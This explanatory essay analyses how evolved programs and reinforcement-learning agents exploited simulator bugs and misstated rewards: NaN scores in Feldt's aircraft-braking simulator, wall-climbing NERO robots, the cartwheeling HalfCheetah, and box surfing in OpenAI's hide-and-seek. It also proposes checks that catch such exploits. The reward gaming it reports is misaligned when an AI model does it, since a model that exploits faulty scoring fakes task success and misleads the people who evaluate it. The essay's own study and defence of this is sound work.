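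The evolved program controlled an arresting system, which catches a landing aircraft with a cable. The cable pulls tape off two drums, and brakes on the drums slow the aircraft. After every 10 m of cable, the program received the length let out and the drum's speed of rotation, and it returned the brake pressure for the next 10 m. Aircraft weighed 4 to 25 tonnes and arrived at 30 to 100 m/s. The program did not receive the mass, so it had to infer it from the motion.

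A good program stops the aircraft close to a target distance. Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), gives this distance as 275 m. The program must never let the aircraft run past 335 m, and it must keep the cable force below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g, and the pull on the hook below what the airframe can bear. Stopping from 100 m/s in 275 m takes an average deceleration of about 1.9 g, two-thirds of the pilot's limit.

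The simulator ran each program on 25 landings and added up penalties for breaking these limits, so a perfect score was zero. If an aircraft ran past 335 m, the program received 80% of the maximum overrun penalty, plus up to 20% more depending on the aircraft's remaining speed. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 programs for 200 generations.

Solutions that did not exploit the bug were hard to find. Feldt took the best program from each of 80 runs and tested it on 10,000 landings. The best of the 80 still broke a limit in 392 landings, and the average program did so in about 1,300. Feldt concludes in the thesis that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

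### A perfect score without braking

Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, report that almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once in 1997, so the task looked easy at first. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and therefore suspected the simulator.

An exploit can take over a population quickly. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) lists a tournament size of five, which normally means that the best of five randomly drawn programs gets to breed. If the early runs used the same setting and programs were copied perfectly, one program with an unbeatable score in a population of 1,000 would grow to about 12% of the population after three generations and 96% after five.

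Lehman and colleagues attribute the exploit to overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the computer to store. In their account, the evolved programs created an enormous force when the hook caught the cable, and the stored number "rolled over" to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and scored a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart as perfectly gentle.

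*An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) describes a different mechanism, in which the evolved programs returned "not a number" (NaN), a special value for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. When a program returned NaN in one state of the simulation, the simulator reached its goal without expending any energy. Soon every program in the population did this. Feldt traced one simulated landing, spotted the fault easily, fixed it, reviewed the rest of the simulator and restarted the experiment.

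The overflow explanation is also physically incomplete. An aircraft with no braking force keeps rolling, runs past 335 m and incurs most of the penalty for overrunning. A force of zero therefore can't produce a perfect score unless something else also removes the aircraft's speed.

### What computers do with numbers that are too large

A large number can turn into zero when a computer stores it as an integer with a fixed number of bits. Eight bits can hold the values 0 to 255, and on most machines a larger result wraps around, leaving the remainder after division by 256, so 200 + 100 gives 44. If a simulator computed force as pressure times area in such integers, 15 × 16 would correctly give 240, but 16 × 16 would give 0. With 32 bits, 65,536 × 65,536 would also give 0.

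An exploit may not need the force to overflow to exactly zero, which would take some luck. Signed integers use half their range for negative numbers, so in 32 bits a force of 3 billion newtons becomes about −1.3 billion. A check for forces above 360,000 newtons would not flag that value either.

Floating-point numbers, which store some digits and an exponent, behave differently. Feldt's simulator was a Java version of an older C program, and Java follows the usual floating-point standard, under which a double-precision result beyond about 1.8 × 10^308 becomes infinity. The scoring code would have penalized infinity because it is larger than any limit. But infinity minus infinity is NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is greater or less than any value returns false.

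| Stored force | How it can arise | Result of the test "force > 360,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Floating-point overflow | True, so a penalty |
| NaN | Infinity minus infinity, or zero divided by zero | False, so no penalty |
| Zero or a negative number | Integer wrap-around | False, so no penalty |

An invented program shows how NaN could produce everything in the two accounts. Let x be the metres of cable paid out, and let the program return

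pressure = exp(2.6x) − exp(2.6x)

Up to 270 m, both terms are finite, the pressure is zero, and the aircraft rolls freely. At 280 m, both terms overflow to infinity, and their difference is NaN. The braking force and the aircraft's speed then become NaN too.

Suppose the simulator runs only while "speed > 0" is true. With a speed of NaN the test is false, so the simulation ends and the aircraft counts as stopped 5 m past the target. Suppose the simulator also finds the largest force by updating a record whenever "new force > record" is true. That test is also false, so the record stays at zero. The program would get an almost perfect score without braking.

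This reconstruction combines an overflow, a recorded force of zero and a NaN in a specific state, and it is a conjecture because it depends on how two comparisons were written in the simulator. The zero could also have arisen in other ways, since Java converts NaN to zero when casting to an integer, and any finite number divided by infinity is zero. Feldt's 1998 paper says that the evolved programs could use floating-point numbers, but this does not determine how the simulator stored its forces.

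Feldt's 2002 account deserves more weight than the later one. The person who ran the experiment wrote it about five years after the event rather than twenty, and it identifies the value that caused the trouble as NaN. The later account also places the landings on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt's second 1998 paper, *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, places them on a runway and cites a US Air Force specification for a portable arresting system. The evidence for the NaN is therefore fairly strong, but it is less certain how the NaN led to a perfect score.

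Either mechanism would be an implementation bug. A shorter time step would not help, since NaN remains NaN however often the simulator updates. A wider number format would only postpone the overflow, and zero divided by zero is undefined in any format. The simulator also ignored the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretching of the tape, and it advanced in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, in which the fastest aircraft travelled about 6 m. These approximations are not given as a cause in either account.

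Feldt calls the simulator faulty for mishandling exceptional values, and this seems right. One could argue that it worked as designed, since it came from earlier research and nobody had written it for controllers that return nonsense. But once it was used to judge randomly generated programs, it had to handle anything they might return.

### The wiggle that climbed walls

*NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives*, or NERO, is a 2005 video game in which players train teams of simulated robots for battle. The robots start without skills, and an evolutionary algorithm improves the neural networks that control them while the player watches. Torque, a commercial game engine, computes the physics.

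Players put up walls so that the robots will learn to go around them. According to Lehman and colleagues, robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle during the game's development that let them climb the walls instead. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in Torque and closed the loophole, after which the robots learned to walk around the walls.

This account does not identify the faulty routine. Many game engines automatically lift a character over small obstacles such as stairs, and a sideways wiggle might trigger that lift repeatedly. Alternatively, each wiggle might push the robot slightly into the wall, with the collision code then pushing it out upwards instead of backwards. In the second case, a shorter time step could weaken the effect, which would point to a numerical approximation.

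Even so, "bug" is a safer label here than it was for Sims's swimmers, because even without a design document it is clear that a wall in a game should stop a walking robot. Such a fault could remain little known because a person testing a wall would probably walk into it, see that it holds, and have no reason to try wiggling in a precise rhythm for several seconds. Evolution, however, would tend to keep any movement that gained a little height, if the height brought a robot closer to its goal.

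### Checks that would have stopped the exploits

A correctly written range check on the brake pressure would have stopped the NaN before it reached the physics. A check that rejects pressures below zero or above the maximum would let NaN through, because both comparisons are false for NaN. The programmer would instead have to accept only pressures that are at least zero and at most the maximum. The two checks give the same results for ordinary numbers, so tests without NaN would not reveal the difference.

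Overflow detection would have caught the version that Lehman and colleagues describe. Floating-point hardware sets one warning flag when a result overflows and another when it is undefined, but standard Java gives programmers no access to these flags, so they have to test for infinity and NaN explicitly. Overflow detection alone would miss a program that divides zero by zero.

A proof that every force stays within representable bounds would give the strongest assurance, but it requires the range check because the force cannot be bounded without a limit on the pressure. The proof must also cover intermediate results. The maximum value of a signed 32-bit integer is almost 6,000 times a force of 360,000 newtons, but multiplying that force by a braking distance of 335,000 mm gives a result about 56 times that maximum.

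Search can help with such proofs by finding counterexamples first. Feldt's thesis describes how Nigel Tracey and colleagues searched a real safety-critical system for inputs that trigger exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), to support proofs that no exceptions can occur. A proof like this would not have been enough for the braking simulator, because floating-point arithmetic in Java produces NaN without raising an exception.

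Checking the energy balance would have revealed the error without any knowledge of number formats. A 10-tonne aircraft landing at 70 m/s has 24.5 million joules of kinetic energy, and the brakes have to absorb nearly all of it. A simulated landing must therefore be wrong if the aircraft comes to rest without the brakes doing any work.

For NERO, number checks would probably have been useless, since a robot halfway up a wall has an ordinary position and speed. A limit on how far a walking robot's feet may rise above the ground would have exposed the climb immediately. It would have stopped robots from benefiting from the bug, though it would not have located the bug.

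### From accident to testing method

In the 1998 paper, Feldt warned that the simulator and scoring code must be free of errors because they are a "single point of failure". This is especially important in an experiment on diversity, because voting protects against faults that differ between versions. If the simulator rewards an exploit, evolution produces the same exploit in all of them, and they will outvote any program that doesn't use it.

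Feldt's 1999 paper also proposes evolving many programs early in a project to learn which requirements are difficult. Feldt evolved 400 braking programs and mapped which landings most of them failed. None exceeded the cable's force limit, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and perhaps cheaper cable might be enough. That suggestion depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which left out the stretching of the tape.

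The 2002 paper turns the accident into a testing method. In Feldt's workbench, WISE, an evolutionary search builds tests for a piece of software and favours those that reveal behaviour that earlier tests did not. The developer then judges whether the behaviour is correct. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers later recognized Feldt's work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies optimizers to programming problems.

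The change of objective matters because the braking search exposed a fault only where it improved the score, while a search for new behaviour can also find harmful faults.

The evidence for the method was modest in 2002. Feldt tried the prototype on one small programming task and did not compare it with random testing, so the trial could not show how much evolution contributed. The thesis cites somewhat better evidence from Michael and McGraw, who tested a 2,046-line program from an autopilot system. A genetic algorithm did best among the search methods they tried, and random testing did worst as programs became more complex. But that study measured how thoroughly the tests exercised the code, not how many faults they found.

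Feldt also warned that having many automatically generated tests can create a false sense of security, and left the developer to decide what counts as a fault. The braking experiment had needed similar judgement. After the search produced the suspicious landings, a person had to notice that their scores were too good and work out why.

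## MuJoCo locomotion agents

MuJoCo is a physics engine for robotics research, and researchers often use it to train locomotion agents, which are policies that make a simulated body run, hop or crawl. Google DeepMind owns the engine and publishes its source code, and the documentation explains many of its approximations. This makes it easier to tell what MuJoCo does by design than it was for Sims's early simulator or for Torque. Even so, when a simulated cheetah cartwheeled so fast that the simulation failed, the researchers did not establish why.

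### What the engine computes in one step

The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation shows the code for a single step. The engine first checks whether any position or velocity has become invalid or too large. It then computes where every body is, which bodies touch, and how the joints would accelerate if nothing touched. The constraint solver finds the contact forces and corrects the accelerations. The engine checks the accelerations, and the integrator moves everything forward by one time step. If any check fails, the engine resets the simulation.

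MuJoCo describes most bodies by their joint angles, as Sims's published system did, so no force can pull an ordinary joint apart. By default, it also ignores collisions between two parts that share a joint, so a thigh can pass through the trunk it hangs from. When computing collisions, the engine replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses it. Objects therefore can't enter a bowl unless the user builds the bowl from several pieces.

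### Soft floors and creeping feet

Contacts in MuJoCo are soft by design, so bodies sink slightly into each other. MuJoCo's current documentation gives an approximate rule for the acceleration at a contact:

actual acceleration = d × reference acceleration + (1 − d) × free acceleration

The free acceleration is the acceleration the body would have without the contact. The reference acceleration is what a spring and damper would produce to push the body back out. The impedance d lies between 0 and 1, and the engine keeps it below 1, so a contact never entirely overrides the free motion.

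MuJoCo's modelling guide derives how deep a resting body sinks. With the usual damping and a constant impedance, the depth is

depth = free acceleration × (1 − d) × T²

where T is the time constant of the contact, 0.02 seconds by default. For a block under gravity and an impedance of 0.9, chosen here as an example, this gives 9.8 × 0.1 × 0.0004 m, or about 0.4 mm. If a user raises T to 0.1 seconds, the block sinks almost 1 cm.

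The time step does not appear in this formula, so the sinking is a modelling approximation. But the engine normally keeps T at or above two time steps to prevent instability. At a step of 0.02 seconds, it raises T to 0.04 seconds, and the block sinks 1.6 mm. Halving the step reduces the depth to 0.4 mm, and further halving has no effect. Someone who tried only the first halving could mistake the modelling approximation for a numerical one.

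Under one of MuJoCo's two friction models, friction slows a sliding foot but doesn't pull it back to where it was. A block on a gentle slope therefore creeps downhill even when friction should hold it still. If the slope alone would accelerate the block at 1 m/s², the same settings make it creep at roughly 1 mm/s. According to the documentation, such slip is inherent to soft contacts, and an optional extra solver pass can suppress it but may cause instabilities.

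MuJoCo's default friction model also makes grip depend on direction. A real foot on a uniform floor can push equally hard in every horizontal direction before it slips. The default model uses a pyramid with four edges, which replaces this circular limit with a diamond inside it. Midway between the diamond's corners, the limit is 1/√2 of the correct value, or about 29% too low. Users can choose a circular limit instead, which the developers recommend trying.

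MuJoCo assumes that every surface recovers fully before the next contact, a simplification similar to the still water in Sims's simulation. Real foam needs time to recover after a finger presses into it, so a second quick press meets less resistance. In MuJoCo, a robot that taps the floor rapidly meets a fully recovered surface each time. Whether a policy can benefit from this depends on how slowly the real surface recovers.

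MuJoCo's developers defend its soft contact model in the *Computation* chapter. The usual alternative treats bodies as perfectly rigid, and they regard both as approximations to reality with their own strengths. They concede that their equations have side effects. For example, a body cannot start to slip without moving slightly away from the surface. They answer that real materials deform too, so an object pushed sideways on a soft surface should rise a little. This is a fair defence of softness in general, but only measurements can show whether a particular model's softness matches a particular foot and floor.

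### A fixed step and a choice of integrators

MuJoCo keeps the time step that the user sets, however violently the body moves, whereas the integrator in Sims's published system adapts its time step. As of September 2026, MuJoCo offers five integrators, none of which is forward Euler, the likely source of the twitching swimmers' energy. The one named Euler updates speed before position and handles joint damping more stably than it handles the other forces. Two "implicit" integrators estimate how forces will change with speed during the step. A Runge-Kutta method calculates the forces four times per step. A new method, called discrete, solves for contact forces and motion together.

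MuJoCo's documentation describes cases where some of its integrators fail. A simulation of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope quickly diverges with Euler, meaning that its values grow without limit. A complicated pendulum also diverges with Euler or the faster implicit method, but Runge-Kutta handles it well. The developers recommend the faster implicit method for most models and Euler only for compatibility with older ones. Many benchmark models are old, and researchers can have good reason to keep an integrator with known weaknesses, because changing it would make new scores hard to compare with published ones.

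### The cartwheeling cheetah

HalfCheetah is a standard task in which a flat, two-legged body moves in a vertical plane. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium library of training tasks, describes the reward in *Half Cheetah*. For each action, the agent earns its forward speed in metres per second minus a penalty for using its motors. The current version weights the speed by 1 and the motor penalty by 0.1. According to Gym's *Half Cheetah*, from the documentation of Gymnasium's predecessor, an episode ends only when it reaches its full length of 1,000 actions, so a cheetah that lands on its back can keep going.

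In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this task with an algorithm called PETS. PETS uses recorded motion to train several neural networks that predict what the body will do next, which together form a learned simulator. Before each action, a planner tests random action sequences in this simulator, keeps those with the best predicted reward and draws new ones near them. By default, it looks 30 actions ahead and draws 500 sequences in each of five rounds, keeping the best tenth each time, for a total of 2,500 candidate plans per decision.

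The agent then acts in MuJoCo, and the resulting motion becomes new training data. These data help correct errors in the learned simulator, because plans that rely on those errors fail in MuJoCo. Plans that rely on MuJoCo's own errors work, and the resulting data train the networks to predict those errors more accurately.

PETS has many settings that a researcher must choose, such as how fast the networks learn and how far ahead the planner looks. Zhang and colleagues automated this choice with several search methods, each limited to about 12,000 trials on HalfCheetah. One method, population-based training, trains a group of agents side by side. Every five trials, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the copies' settings. Selection by score therefore happens both among each agent's plans and among the agents.

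When population-based training adjusted the networks' learning settings, its five best agents reached scores of around 50,000. Some of the tuned agents stopped running and cartwheeled continuously. Some agents moved so fast that the simulator stopped with an overflow error, and the researchers ended their plots once a third of the agents had hit this error.

In fresh evaluations, the tuned settings scored about ten times as high as settings chosen by human experts. Random search and Hyperband did better than population-based training in those evaluations, so the high scores did not depend on one tuning method.

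One variant of population-based training accidentally prevented the cartwheel by returning agents to an earlier state when their scores dropped. Most of its agents ended with a fast run that scored near 10,000. A cheetah has to fall over before it can roll, and falling lowers the score at first, so the variant reset stumbling agents before any of them could learn the faster rolling gait. A short planning horizon also kept agents from learning the higher-scoring gaits, although they did well in the first ten trials.

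### The reward, missing limits and the integrator

In one caption, Zhang and colleagues blame a bug in MuJoCo that led to numerical overflow, but in another they blame a bug in the HalfCheetah environment that lets the forward speed rise to infinity. They report no test with a shorter time step or a different integrator. The gait, its speed and the final crash may also have separate causes.

The gait results from the reward, which does not require the cheetah to stay upright. A real machine of the same shape would also earn points by rolling forward. The objective was misstated if the designers wanted the cheetah to run, but the cartwheel is a legitimate solution if they wanted only speed.

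A score of 50,000 over 1,000 actions means the cheetah averages at least 50 m/s, or 180 km/h. If it rolls like a wheel with a radius of half a metre, it turns at 100 radians per second, or about 16 times per second. A foot at the rim then accelerates at 5,000 m/s², roughly 500 times gravity, and a 1 kg foot pulls on its leg with a force of 5,000 newtons. A real leg would have to be very strong to withstand this, but the joints in the simulation cannot break.

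As a modelling approximation, MuJoCo simulations can also omit physical limits on speed. A plain MuJoCo motor delivers the same torque at any joint speed, whereas a real motor weakens as it speeds up. The engine computes air resistance only if the model includes a surrounding medium. At 50 m/s, a body with a frontal area of 0.1 m² would meet about 150 newtons of air drag, more than the weight of a 14 kg body.

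The speed does not require extra energy from a numerical error. Accelerating a 10 kg body to 50 m/s takes 12,500 joules, and the spin takes at most another 12,500. An episode lasts 50 seconds if each action covers five physics steps of 0.01 seconds. The average power over that time is at most 500 watts, plus whatever the impacts with the floor absorb. A single joint turning at 10 radians per second with a torque of 50 newton metres delivers 500 watts.

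A numerical error may still have contributed. At 100 radians per second, the body turns 57 degrees in a physics step of 0.01 seconds. The floor's default time constant is 0.02 seconds, so the body turns almost a third of a circle while the contact is still responding. Neither the integrator nor the contact model can be accurate under those conditions, and their errors could add or remove energy.

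The overflow is easier to explain by the length of the step. A leg on a spinning trunk behaves like a pendulum, with centrifugal force in place of gravity. If its hinge is a distance R from the centre of rotation and its mass is a distance L from the hinge, small swings have an angular frequency of

w = spin rate × √(R/L)

The leg swings faster as the trunk spins faster. An Euler-type integrator stays stable only while the leg's swing frequency w, in radians per second, times the time step is below 2. With R equal to L and a step of 0.01 seconds, the limit is a trunk spin of 200 radians per second, which corresponds to 100 m/s for the half-metre wheel. A cheetah that accelerated steadily from rest and averaged 50 m/s would reach that speed at the end of the episode. Above it, errors in the leg's swing grow with each step and can lead to a runaway.

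This calculation leaves out joint springs, damping and contact with the floor, and the integrator used in those runs is not on record, so the close match is partly luck. But it gives a testable prediction that halving the time step would double the speed at which the simulation breaks. If missing physical limits explain the cheetah's speed and the integrator explains only the crash, a smaller step would let the cheetah cartwheel faster and score more. If errors in simulating contact with the floor supply much of the energy, the score would fall.

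The overflow itself probably did not produce reward. Each action is scored on the change in position, so the forward rewards add up to the total distance covered divided by the duration of one action. If the engine reset the cheetah to its starting point after a failed check, the next score would be negative enough to cancel everything it had earned by moving forward. In Feldt's braking task, by contrast, an invalid number seems to have produced the perfect score.

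The evidence suggests that a misstated objective caused the cartwheel, modelling approximations caused most of the speed, and a numerical approximation caused the crash. An implementation bug in MuJoCo is possible, but it isn't needed to explain anything in the published account.

### Errors in the code around the engine

A locomotion task also includes code that reads the engine's results, computes the reward and ends the episode. A mistake in this code can corrupt the score even when the physics works correctly. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists several such faults, which version 5 corrected. By then, hundreds of academic papers, perhaps thousands, had used the MuJoCo tasks.

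| Fault before version 5 | Effect on the score | What an agent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for healthy posture on unhealthy steps | Too high after a fall | At most one extra step's reward if a fall ends the episode |
| Contact cost always zero | Penalty for hard contacts missing | Freedom to stamp or crash into the floor |
| Friction of 0.9 on one foot and 1.9 on the other | None directly, but the motion changes | A lopsided gait that pushes off with the better foot |
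| Wrong values in the diagnostic data | None | Nothing, unless a researcher builds a reward from them |

All four look like implementation bugs, since the code or the model file differed from what was evidently intended. Only the foot friction changes how a body moves, and even there the engine correctly simulated the values it was given.

The effect of the posture reward fault depends on when the episode ends. Ant, a four-legged robot in the same collection, earns 1 point per healthy step by default. If an ant falls at step 20 and the episode stops there, the fault raises its posture reward from 19 to 20. If it falls at step 1,000, the extra point hardly matters. The fault therefore distorts short episodes most, which may be why the Farama Foundation found that agents learned faster after the correction. In a task that continued after a fall, a similar fault could reward a robot for lying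 still.

The missing contact forces are the best documented case. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a discussion on GitHub, users reported that 84 of the 111 numbers the ant observes, those representing contact forces, were always zero under MuJoCo 2.0, even though the ant was standing on the ground. Humanoid, a two-legged task, had the same fault. The floor still held the robots up, so the engine was applying contact forces but not reporting them where the task code read them. This may be because, according to the current documentation, the engine runs one of its force calculations, which follows the contact solution, only if a sensor needs it.

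The zeroed contact forces affected the reward as well as the observations. The Farama Foundation gives Ant's reward as the posture and forward rewards minus penalties for motor use and contact forces. With those forces at zero, the contact penalty vanishes, and a gait that slams its feet down scores as well as a gentle one at the same speed.

Participants in the GitHub discussion disagreed about how much this damaged published research. One argued that comparisons between algorithms are still valid if both ran on the same version, and that the task might even be harder without the contact information. Another worried that one algorithm could beat another under MuJoCo 2.0 but lose to it under version 1.5. Both can be right, because a comparison can be fair in giving both algorithms the same faulty task, yet the winner may be the one that better exploits the fault.

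Neither the Farama Foundation's list nor the GitHub discussion mentions an agent that exploited any of these faults. This is weak evidence that none did, because an ant that stamps too hard looks much like any other simulated ant and is less likely to be noticed than a cheetah that cartwheels. Researchers who kept their old policies could check by scoring them again with the corrected code. A policy with an unusually large contact cost may have exploited a fault, though it might also have stamped without gaining anything by it, since nothing discouraged stamping.

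### Moving a policy to another engine

Running a policy in a second physics engine is a useful but inconclusive test for exploits. A high score that depends on an error in the first engine should disappear in an engine without that error, but the score can also drop for other reasons, and an exploit can still work in the second engine.

Suppose researchers train one policy in engine A and another in engine B, then test each policy in both. The scores below are invented:

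| | Trained in A, tested in A | Trained in A, tested in B | Trained in B, tested in B | Trained in B, tested in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile policies | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Possible exploit in A | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 480 |

In the top row, each policy loses 60% of its score when moved to the other engine. Both have probably adapted to details such as the exact grip of the floor, and neither engine allows a better score than the other. In the bottom row, the policy from B works almost as well in A, so ordinary gaits work in both engines. The policy from A collapses in B, although in A it scored twice as high as any policy found in B. This pattern points to an exploit in A, but B might instead prevent a legitimate movement, as Sims's water ruled out a real swimming stroke. Retraining the collapsed policy in B would show whether it can recover the same behaviour with small adjustments.

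When a policy scores lower after moving to a different simulator or version, the physics may not be the cause. An ant policy that had learned to use contact forces would lose 84 of its inputs when moved to MuJoCo 2.0, so its score could fall even if every body responded to forces exactly as before. Researchers therefore have to check that the observations, rewards and ending conditions match before they interpret a transfer.

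Matching the physics is also difficult. Newton, a newer engine that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), can use MuJoCo's solver. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, that solver ignores the collision radius stored in a Newton model because MuJoCo computes its own. Newton also zeroes a margin that governs when MuJoCo registers inactive contacts, and Newton's collision code supports non-convex shapes that MuJoCo's does not. These are reasonable engineering choices, but they mean that two simulations with the same solver and robot file can treat a contact differently.

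Two engines may share the approximation that a policy exploits. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* describes a contact method similar to MuJoCo's, with a friction pyramid that makes grip depend slightly on direction. A robot that gained speed by sliding along the diagonal where grip is weaker could do so in both engines. The cartwheeling cheetah's gait would probably also work in both, because an engine without air resistance or breakable joints would allow the same speeds. A similar score in a second engine is therefore evidence against an exploit only to the extent that the two engines differ in the relevant approximation.

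GPU simulators can also introduce numerical error. They run many copies of a task at once, and users sometimes save time by stopping the constraint solver before it has finished. MuJoCo's documentation mentions this practice for MJX, the version of the engine that runs on GPUs. Stopping early makes the contact forces depend partly on the solver's starting guess, which comes from the previous step and would hardly affect the result if the solver finished. A policy could learn motions that exploit the remaining error.

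MuJoCo can check for solver error without a second physics engine. It works backwards from the motion it has just computed to the forces that would have produced it, then compares these with the forces it applied. A large difference shows that the solver stopped too early. If a policy performed best when the differences were large, it would plausibly be exploiting the solver, and running more solver iterations would test this. The check cannot detect a soft floor or missing air resistance, because the backward calculation uses the same equations as the simulation.

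## Hide-and-seek agents and the disputed case of box surfing

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used the MuJoCo physics simulator for a game of hide-and-seek between two teams, and the agents found several ways to win that nobody had planned. In the best known, box surfing, an agent stands on a box and rides it across the floor. The forces involved suggest that the simulator worked correctly and that box surfing resulted from how the researchers made the agents move, although some later accounts call it a simulator bug.

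### The game and its six strategies

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) set one to three hiders against one to three seekers. The arena contains fixed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Each agent is a sphere that can push itself horizontally, turn, grab the closest object or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

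A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders earn 1 point if all are hidden and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

Both teams trained by reinforcement learning against each other, so each new strategy gave the other team a problem to solve.

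| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | After box surfing |

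These figures are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues report that their default model needed 132.3 million games to reach the ramp-locking stage.

The researchers expected no further strategies after the hiders learned to lock both ramps at the edge of the arena. Agents can push themselves only horizontally, so they cannot jump onto a box without help. The seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, ride it to the fort and drop in. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' reward still kept falling, probably because the smaller teams often ran out of time.

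### Running away behind a shield

Early versions of the arena had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, reports that the hiders grabbed a wall, ran backwards behind it forever and always won. Packt Hub, a technology site, reports that the hiders carried a box, but only in rare cases. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the game. The "wall" was probably an elongated box, since the walls in the published game do not move.

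A person with a head start and a large board could also escape across an endless plain, so the physics was not at fault. The objective was misstated, because the score rewarded hiders for staying out of sight without requiring them to stay in the arena. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a weakness of the environment because the fix changed the environment as well as the reward, adding walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

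The penalty has to recur to be effective. Staying hidden rather than being in view is worth 2 points per step, so five of the game's 144 scored steps would offset a single 10-point penalty. A hider that loses 10 points at every step outside never gains by escaping.

The tactic did not disappear completely. When Baker and colleagues trained single hiders against single seekers without walls, the hiders again learned to run away and use boxes as movable shields. This was a legitimate way to hide if they stayed within the square.

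### Pushing a ramp through a wall

The hiders also learned to remove a ramp from the game instead of locking it. They pushed it into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, and it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers blaming MuJoCo's contact physics.

A real ramp would not pass through a solid wall, so the simulation is at fault, but it is not clear which part. MuJoCo's soft contacts let a ramp sink slightly into a wall, but with the contact settings used earlier for the resting block, sinking 10 cm would take a steady force of about 250 times the ramp's weight. Speed is a more likely explanation, because a ramp moving at 5 m/s covers 10 cm in 0.02 seconds, the contact's default time constant. Once most of the ramp's edge is past the middle of a thin wall, the shortest way out may be on the far side, and the collision code may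 push the ramp out there.

Someone with the original model could test this by repeating the push, first with a smaller time step and the same contact softness, then with a stiffer contact. If the smaller time step kept the ramp inside, the cause would be a numerical approximation. If only the stiffer contact did, the cause would be the chosen softness, which is a modelling approximation. If the ramp escaped in both tests, the collision routine would be the next thing to check. Baker and colleagues report no such tests, so the cause remains undetermined.

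"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also describes a simpler version of the game, in which the hiders defend a single room and agents lose points if they take an object outside the environment. This penalty would discourage the trick whatever its cause in the engine, much as a height limit would have discouraged the robots in NERO from climbing walls.

### Launching off a ramp

Seekers also used ramps in an unexpected way. Packt Hub reports that a seeker could launch itself upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This could mean that the seeker ran up a ramp standing against the wall, or that it drove the ramp into the wall and the impact threw the seeker upwards.

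An agent can run up a ramp without any simulator error, as skateboarders and motorcyclists do in real life. Driving the ramp into the wall might push the two into each other until the contact forces threw them apart, much as VoxCAD's floor threw out the soft robots' cells that had sunk into it.

An energy check could help distinguish an ordinary ramp jump from a launch caused by an error in the contact calculation. For example, a 10 kg agent that reaches a ramp at 5 m/s has 125 joules of kinetic energy. If it pushes itself forward with 120 newtons over the ramp's 1 m length, it gains at most another 120 joules. Even if all of this energy went into height, the agent would rise only 2.5 m. A higher launch would mean that the contact calculation had added energy, while a lower one would be consistent with an ordinary jump but would not rule out a smaller error. No measured heights or repairs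 are on record for this case, so its cause also remains undetermined.

### Why a walker cannot surf

Baker and colleagues attribute box surfing to the move action, which applies a force to the agent whether or not the agent is on the ground. If the agent is also grabbing the box beneath it, the box moves with the agent.

If a 10 kg agent stands on a 20 kg box, and the coefficient of friction is 0.2 both under the box and on top of it, the floor can resist sliding with a force of up to 0.2 × 30 × 9.8, or about 59 newtons.

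Now replace the agent with a walker in spiked shoes. The walker's feet push the box backwards with 120 newtons, and the box pushes the feet forwards just as hard. Without a handhold, the walker would run off the front while the box slid backwards. A walker who holds on to stay aboard pulls the box forwards with 120 newtons, which cancels the push of the feet. However hard the walker pushes, the forces between walker and box add up to zero. Only the floor could move the pair, and it has no reason to push a stationary box. (The exception is jerking back and forth, like the person on the swivel chair.)

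The simulated agent has an extra force on it that does not come from the box. For the pair,

total mass × acceleration = force on the agent − floor friction

With a force of 120 newtons, the acceleration is (120 − 59) / 30, or about 2 m/s².

| Horizontal force, in newtons | Walker holding on | Simulated agent |
|---|---|---|
| On the rider, from outside the pair | 0 | 120 forwards |
| On the rider, from the box | 120 forwards and 120 backwards | 100 backwards |
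| On the box, from the rider | 120 backwards and 120 forwards | 100 forwards |
| On the box, from the floor | 0 | 59 backwards |
| Acceleration of the pair | 0 | 2 m/s² forwards |

Box surfing also requires the grab. Without it, the agent could move the box only through friction, which reaches at most 20 newtons on top of the box. The box needs 59 newtons to slide, so it would stay put and the agent would slide off. The grab acts as a rigid link that can carry the full 100 newtons. The agent must be close to the box to grab it, and an agent standing on the box is close enough.

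Unlike a real push, the simulated force that moves an agent has no equal and opposite force. This hardly matters while the agent moves across the floor, because a real runner's backward push would not move the floor. The simplification fails on a movable box, where a real runner's backward push would act on the box and cancel the forward motion.

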